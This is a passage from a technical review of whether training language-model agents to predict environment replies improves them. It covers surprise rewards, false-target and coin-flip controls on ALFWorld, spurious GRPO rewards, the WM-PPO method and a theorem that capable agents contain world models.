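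ECHO, PaW and DGS-WM don't give the agent this incentive, because they use prediction as a loss and not as a reward. For an action $a$ after history $h$, with reply $o$, the two approaches change the weights in these directions:

$$\text{surprise as a reward:} \quad -\log p_\theta(o \mid h, a)\;\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid h)$$

$$\text{prediction as a loss:} \quad \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(o \mid h, a)$$

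A reward for surprise makes an action more likely in proportion to how surprising its reply was. The prediction loss contains no term for the choice of action. Random output, such as the reply to `echo $RANDOM`, can therefore waste training on a useless update, but the loss gives the agent no credit for having run the command.

RWML, which rewards predictions with the right meaning, isn't exposed to this problem either, even though it uses reinforcement learning. It rewards the prediction after the action has been recorded.

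The problem can return when trainers choose which text to train on. Prime Intellect suggests that training only on tokens above a minimum loss might prevent overfitting. Such a filter would keep every random number and product code, because their loss stays high. RWML's filter, which removes most of the easily predicted examples, has the same bias. PaW avoids this bias by selecting on uncertainty about the action, not the reply.

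Curiosity researchers usually solve the problem by rewarding improvement in prediction instead of prediction error. An agent is rewarded when its loss on a traceback falls from 5.6 nats to 0.1, but gets nothing for predicting a random number once it has learned the number's range. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) tests such a reward in a grid where half of the cells show 200 random pixels. The best possible prediction for each pixel is 0.5, so the error never falls below $\sqrt{200} \times 0.5 \approx 7.07$, and watching these cells brings no lasting improvement. In a code-guessing game with unreliable feedback, *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026) found that rewarding surprise gave worse results than a random baseline, while two other information-based rewards still worked.

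In *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026) argue that an agent is curious only if it chooses actions because it expects to learn from them. By this definition, a prediction loss doesn't make an agent curious, because the task reward determines which commands the agent prefers and it learns from whatever they happen to reveal. A terminal agent that deliberately explored to improve its predictions would have to deal with the noisy TV problem.

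### The environments compared

The table applies the four criteria to seven kinds of environment. An asterisk marks an entry inferred from how the environment works, because none of the studies measured or described it. The last column summarizes what happened when agents learned to predict the replies. These results don't match the criteria exactly. WebShop scores poorly on the random-text criterion but has some of the largest gains, and prediction alone made agents worse even in text games with very regular replies. The criteria seem more useful for judging how carefully a trainer must choose the loss, and how often the agent can repeat its tasks, than for judging whether prediction will help.

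| Environment | Follows from the action | Can be worked out without memorizing | Complex enough | Little random text | Effect of learning to predict replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal | yes | mostly | yes | partly: times, process numbers | gains without demonstrations, mixed results after them |
| Code interpreter | yes | yes | yes | yes* | better on new Forth problems, slow to overfit |
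| Text game (ALFWorld) | yes | yes, if the full state is known | partly* | mostly* | gains alongside rewards, often harm when used alone |
| App interfaces (AppWorld) | yes* | partly*: depends on stored data | yes* | partly*: identifiers | gains with self-distillation, harm when used alone |
| Customer-service tools (τ-bench) | partly*: the customer's messages vary | partly* | yes* | mostly* | gains with self-distillation, harm when used alone |
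| Web search | partly | rarely | yes | partly* | small gains, mainly in larger models, and early overfitting |
| Web pages (WebShop) | partly* | partly | yes* | no: product codes | clear gains with a low weight or a loss that limits noise |

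## Do the gains come from understanding the environment?

The usual explanation for the gains from prediction is that an agent can choose better commands when it knows what they will do. A rival explanation is that extra training changes an agent's behaviour whatever the targets contain. Hundreds of updates on household tasks also give a model practice at reasoning before it answers and can shift it away from bad habits. Comparing an agent before and after training can't separate these explanations, because an improvement is consistent with both. Training on wrong targets can help separate them, because the gains should persist only if the rival explanation is right.

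### False targets and coin flips

In September 2026, Che, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, tested wrong targets on RWML, the method that rewards written predictions for being close in meaning to the real reply. They gave Qwen2.5-7B a task from ALFWorld, the history so far and an action, and had it reason and then write the next observation. The model wrote eight predictions for each of about 20,000 recorded steps, and GRPO compared them. The reward differed between three versions of the training:

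- True targets: RWML's usual reward, based on the game's actual reply.
- Mismatched targets: the rule was the same, but the comparison was with a real reply from a different step.
- Coin flips: each prediction earned 1 or 0 at random.

No version asked the model to choose an action or rewarded it for finishing a task. Afterwards, each model attempted every test task 64 times, with up to 30 steps per attempt. In one setting the prompt listed the valid actions, and in the other it only explained how to write them. Another language model judged the predictions on 1,200 new steps. All figures are percentages:

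| Measure | Untrained | True targets | Mismatched targets | Coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 45.8 | 57.0 | 27.3 | 52.8 |
| pass@1, actions listed | 11.5 | 37.3 | 34.6 | 30.4 |
| pass@64, actions listed | 56.2 | 83.9 | 83.2 | 87.2 |
| pass@1, actions not listed | 0.0 | 9.0 | 14.5 | 14.3 |
| pass@64, actions not listed | 1.1 | 52.9 | 70.8 | 74.1 |

Mismatched targets made the model much worse at prediction than it was before training, yet they preserved 89% of the gain in pass@1 when the possible actions were listed. Coin-flip targets preserved 73%. Without the list, true targets did worst of the three, although knowing how the game works should help most when an agent has to work out for itself which actions are possible.

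Che and colleagues found a similar pattern in two further experiments. On ScienceWorld, the untrained model solved 19 of 200 tasks at least once in 64 attempts, compared with 23 after training on true targets, 29 on mismatched ones and 32 with coin flips. In self-distillation on ALFWorld, the teacher saw either the true next reply or a false one. With listed actions, pass@1 was 29.3% with true replies and 26.7% with false ones. Across the three experiments, mismatched targets lowered prediction accuracy by 15 to 62 points but lowered pass@1 by less than 3 points.

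### What changed instead

Even with the valid actions listed, 63% of the untrained agent's steps produced no executed action, because the game couldn't parse the command or the action was impossible at that point. After training, this share was 19% with true targets, 14% with mismatched ones and 20% with coin flips. The share of steps spent repeating the same cycle of actions and observations fell from 25% to between 2% and 3%. Based on these figures and the average length of an attempt, the untrained agent carried out about 11 actions per attempt and the trained ones 19 to 21. An agent that carries out nearly twice as many actions per attempt will solve more tasks even if it understands the game no better.

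The trained models also compared possible next actions more often, in 9.7% to 12.7% of their steps, compared with 7.7% for the untrained model. This evidence is weaker because it comes from 300 steps per model, and even the largest difference is only about twice its standard error. A language model labeled the steps. When people checked 60 steps that it had marked as containing a change of mind, they agreed with 40.

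An agent can act well despite making a false prediction. In one example, an agent trained on mismatched targets had to heat an apple and was standing at an open microwave. It reasoned that the microwave wouldn't work and considered the stove, but tried the microwave anyway. This heated the apple, and the agent went on to finish the task.

Mismatched targets are real ALFWorld replies, so rewarding a model for output that resembles them could still teach it what replies usually look like and which objects exist. Coin flips carry no information about the environment, so their effect is harder to explain.

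### How much depends on the right reward

A further control helps to estimate how much of the gain depends on correct information. Che and colleagues computed the normal rewards for each group of eight predictions, then shuffled them within the group. A shuffled reward says as little about the prediction that receives it as a coin flip does. This gives three runs with uninformative rewards:

| Reward | pass@1, listed | pass@64, listed | pass@1, not listed | pass@64, not listed |
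|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flips | 30.4% | 87.2% | 14.3% | 74.1% |
| Shuffled, from true targets | 28.4% | 71.5% | 6.2% | 44.9% |
| Shuffled, from mismatched targets | 31.7% | 75.6% | 11.2% | 63.1% |

When the actions are listed, all three runs beat the untrained model by at least 17 points at pass@1, so the coin-flip result wasn't a single lucky run. Without the list, however, their pass@64 scores span 29 points. The runs aren't exact repeats, because shuffling preserves how many predictions in each group earned a reward, but a spread this wide suggests that the poor result for true targets without the list could be due to chance.

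Shuffling the true-target rewards lowered pass@1 with listed actions from 37.3% to 28.4%. By this comparison, about a third of the 25.8-point gain came from rewarding the right predictions, and the other two thirds remained even with shuffled rewards. With mismatched targets, shuffling lowered pass@1 by only 2.8 points. Correct information seems to have helped, but much less than the usual before-and-after comparison suggests.

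### Spurious rewards in mathematics

Researchers had already seen uninformative rewards improve language models. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and random rewards, and its score on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, rose by 21.4 points. Rewarding correct answers added 29.1 points, and rewarding only wrong answers added 24.1. Random and wrong-answer rewards mostly failed to improve Llama and OLMo models.

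*Spurious Rewards* (2025) attributes the gains from random rewards to GRPO's clipping, which can favour behaviour the model already prefers. For example, Qwen2.5-Math already tended to reason by writing Python code, and the share of answers in which it did so rose from 65% to over 90%. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) instead attributes the gains to contamination, meaning the model had seen the test problems during pre-training. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), Qwen2.5-Math-7B can complete a MATH-500 problem exactly from its first 60% in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. On newly created arithmetic problems, only correct rewards gave steady gains.

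Neither explanation covers every case. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Exploration vs Exploitation* that the clipping effect is too small to act as a learning signal, and they report gains from random rewards on some Llama models too. Clipping is also an unlikely cause in the agent audit, because its settings call for only one update per batch, which happens before any probability has moved far enough to be clipped. For all the GRPO runs, the settings include a small bonus for varied output, which pushes the model in a consistent direction whatever the rewards are. The audit doesn't isolate the effect of this bonus.

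Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, found that the gains from random rewards depend on the starting model and the prompt. They trained two versions of OLMo-2-7B, one from the end of pre-training and one from slightly later, on identical answers with identical random rewards. Over 16 runs, the later version gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier one 2.9. They also tested replacing the mathematics questions with random tokens. When the prompt kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without that instruction, no run exceeded 23%.

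This may explain part of the ALFWorld result. Every prediction prompt in the audit described a household task and asked the model to reason step by step, so even random updates could strengthen useful behaviour that the prompt had brought out. Luck also matters a lot. In one set of 16 runs with random rewards, the average gain was 4.5 points, but the best run went from 13.5% to 80.0%.

### How far the audit reaches

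The audit tested one older model family, mostly on small text games, and its agents started out very weak. In the RWML experiments, ordinary GRPO with task rewards brought the same 7B model to about 80% on ALFWorld. The audit therefore covers an early stage of learning, when an agent can improve a lot just by writing valid commands and not repeating itself.

Che and colleagues tried one visual environment, VisualWebArena, in which an agent uses websites through screenshots. Coin-flip training raised the number of tasks solved at least once in 64 attempts from 70 to 80 out of 201. Their 95% interval for this gain runs from 1 to 19 tasks, and pass@1 rose only from 11.5% to 12.7%. They did not also train with true targets, so this result shows that random rewards can help there, but not whether correct predictions would help more.

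The audit also didn't test ECHO's loss. It rewarded or distilled the model's written predictions in a separate stage without task rewards. False targets may do more harm under a cross-entropy loss like ECHO's, because it pushes the model towards every token of the false reply, while a reward for resemblance leaves the model free to write its own text. When Zhang and colleagues shuffled the observations in ActObs, pass@1 more than halved.

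Correct replies may also matter more for later training than for immediate performance. Che and colleagues cite a Rubik's cube experiment by Gupta and colleagues (2025), in which models whose internal states represented the cube more accurately gained more from later GRPO training. The audit did not include a later GRPO stage.

### Predicting a change and knowing whether it helps

Perfectly predicting the terminal's reply doesn't show whether a command is a good idea, because good and bad commands can produce the same reply. In the CSV task, editing line 4 of `report.py` produces no output and exit code 0. So does `rm sales.csv`, which deletes the table and makes the task impossible.

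An agent's chance of success after action $a$ depends on two things:

$$Q(h, a) = \sum_o P(o \mid h, a)\; V(h, a, o)$$

Here $h$ is the history, $P$ is the probability of reply $o$, and $V$ is the agent's chance of eventually succeeding after that reply. A prediction loss trains only $P$. The value $V$ depends on the task and on what the agent can still do, so learning it requires information about success.

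The size of a change in the text is a poor guide to how useful it is for the task. In ALFWorld, opening a cabinet can reveal a long list of irrelevant objects, while heating a mug produces one short sentence but may be what the task requires.

A signal can depend on the environment's true reply and still mislead. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Observation-Calibrated Self-Distillation* (2026) scores each action by how much the environment's reply to it changes the probabilities a teacher model gives that action. The paper reports that this score can distinguish valid from invalid steps, and that a test using replies swapped in from other steps showed the score depends mainly on the right reply. But when Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried the method in *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next*, the teacher's judgement separated valid from invalid actions well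 only on ALFWorld. On ScienceWorld, where replies are longer, it ranked invalid actions above valid ones more than three quarters of the time.

Gao and colleagues' own method, WM-PPO, published in November 2026, combines prediction with an estimate of value. It builds on PPO, whose second model, called the critic, estimates the agent's chance of success. A separate world model learns to predict replies from the agent's rollouts. Training then works as follows:

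1. At each step, the agent samples four possible actions and carries out the first.
2. The world model predicts the reply to each different action.
3. The critic estimates the chance of success after each predicted reply.
4. The update makes the action with the highest estimate more likely and the others less likely. The average of the estimates also serves as an extra target for the critic.

If one of the four samples has the highest estimate, it gets a weight of +0.75 and the others get −0.25 each. The trainer then scales these weights by how reliable such comparisons have been. It measures reliability by returning to random steps of earlier attempts, trying a different action and playing on to see which choice leads to success.

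The scaling matters because the critic is often wrong. In an early test on ALFWorld, it ranked only 57% of action pairs correctly, barely better than chance. But when one action led to success in all three trial continuations and the other in none, it ranked 11 of 12 pairs correctly.

### Tests of WM-PPO

Before using the method for full training, Gao and colleagues tested its parts on a partly trained agent based on Qwen3-4B. They had the agent propose four actions at each step and compared ways of choosing among them. Taking the most common proposal solved 56.9% of ALFWorld tasks. When the critic chose instead, the agent solved 61.7% with predictions from an untrained world model, 66.4% with predictions from a trained one and 70.4% with the game's real responses. Better predictions led to better actions here because the critic could use them to choose among the proposals.

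A further experiment tested whether the agent could learn from these choices. The agent played 500 new games, and a single round of updates trained it towards the action the critic preferred at each step. Acting without the critic or world model, the updated agent scored 65.3%, up from 57.1%. The same number of updates on the same data, but towards the agent's most common proposal, gave 56.9%, so extra training alone does not explain the gain.

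Full training started from a shared, partly trained agent. The table gives success rates when the agent always takes its most likely action. They are averages over three runs, except for the prediction loss and the fixed world model, which had one run each:

| Training | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 63.5% | 39.3% |
| PPO with about 40% more interaction | 83.1% | 43.8% |
| PPO with PaW's prediction loss | 85.4% | 35.6% |
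| PPO with the extra branches only | 78.5% | 40.8% |
| Branches and learned action values, without predicted replies | 84.4% | 46.1% |
| WM-PPO with a fixed world model, no extra critic target | 76.3% | 38.7% |
| WM-PPO without the extra critic target | 88.4% | 47.2% |
| WM-PPO | 87.5% | 52.9% |

WM-PPO gained 24.0 points over PPO on ALFWorld and 13.6 on ScienceWorld, with roughly the same amount of interaction. Exploring the extra branches alone added 15 points on ALFWorld but only 1.5 on ScienceWorld, so most of the ScienceWorld gain came from comparing actions and from the better critic.

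Training with a prediction loss but no value estimate worked nearly as well as WM-PPO on ALFWorld but worse than plain PPO on ScienceWorld. Many ScienceWorld tasks require the agent to prepare something before it commits to an answer. In one task, the agent must select a non-living thing and move it to a box. If it selects the air, it can keep acting but can't move the air into the box. The critics assigned this choice a low value, and none of 24 real continuations from it succeeded, compared with 19 of 24 after going to the hallway instead.

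It is less clear how much prediction contributes than how much valuation does. One control learned the value of each action directly from past results, without predicting replies. It came within 4.0 points of the comparable version of WM-PPO on ALFWorld and 1.1 on ScienceWorld, differences smaller than the variation between its own runs. The fixed world model did much worse than one that kept learning, but that result comes from a single run, which is weak evidence when results vary this much.

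Training with WM-PPO took 2.7 to 3.8 times as many GPU-hours as training with PPO, and the trainer must be able to return the environment to an earlier state. Gao and colleagues tested the method mainly on one 4-billion-parameter model in two text games.

In SELF's ablation, the prediction loss helped only alongside a second loss that taught the agent how to use the replies. This result is consistent with the distinction between predicting and using a prediction.

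### The theorem that capable agents contain world models

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent able to reach a wide enough range of long-term goals must have learned a model of its environment, however it was trained. This seems to favour the usual explanation that the gains come from understanding the environment.

The proof extracts the model from the agent's choices. Suppose a download command works 70% of the time, and the agent can choose whether its goal is to get at most $k$ successes in 100 runs or more than $k$. A competent agent chooses the first goal when $k$ is well above 70 and the second when it is well below. The value of $k$ at which the agent switches gives an estimate of the success rate, without anyone asking the agent for a prediction.

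In general, let $P$ be the probability that an action in one state leads to a certain next state, and $\hat{P}$ the estimate recovered from the agent's choices. The error is at most

$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

where $n$ is the largest number of subgoals in a sequence, and $\delta$ limits how far the agent falls short of the best possible success rate. With $P = 0.7$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the maximum error is about 0.23 for $n = 10$ and 0.07 for $n = 100$. Agents that handle longer sequences must therefore contain more accurate models.

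The original theorem assumes that the agent sees the full state and never chooses at random, but neither is true of a typical terminal agent. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents without these restrictions. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that optimizes only the immediate result of its next action doesn't need a world model.

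The theorem by Richens and colleagues shows that a broadly capable agent must have a world model. It doesn't show that improving the world model, for example by adding a prediction loss, will make an agent more capable. An agent could acquire the model through task rewards alone. Richens and colleagues also stress that their result proves that the model exists in the agent's behaviour, not that the agent uses it to plan.

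The theorem also doesn't require an agent to predict replies word for word. In the ECHO experiments, GRPO made agents much better at terminal tasks while hardly changing how well they predicted terminal output. This result is consistent with the theorem because good choices depend on only some of the facts in a reply, and because these agents were far from the general competence the theorem assumes.

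### What a convincing study would need

To show that an agent benefits from understanding its environment, a study has to rule out the other effects of training. For a method like ECHO, the most useful controls would be these:

- Train on real terminal output from the wrong commands, with the same loss, weight and number of updates. The control has to run through the final stage of reinforcement learning, since an effect may appear only there.
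- Add a control with random or shuffled rewards wherever the method rewards predictions. A reward for correct formatting isn't enough, because it stops producing updates once every prediction has the right format, while coin flips keep changing the model.
- Measure prediction on a fixed set of rollouts from another agent, and check whether the versions that predict better also act better.
- Count failed commands and loops, and include an agent that already avoids both. Otherwise, learning to write valid commands can look like learning how the environment works.
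- Compare the method with a baseline that gets the same computation and interaction. In Gao and colleagues' ALFWorld tests, about 40% more interaction raised PPO by almost 20 points.
- Use more than one model family, as Shao and colleagues recommend.
- Repeat the training, not just the test. The three PPO runs on ALFWorld had a standard deviation of 9.8 points. If two methods both varied that much, the difference between their three-run averages would have a standard error of 8 points, more than many of the gains that papers in this field report.
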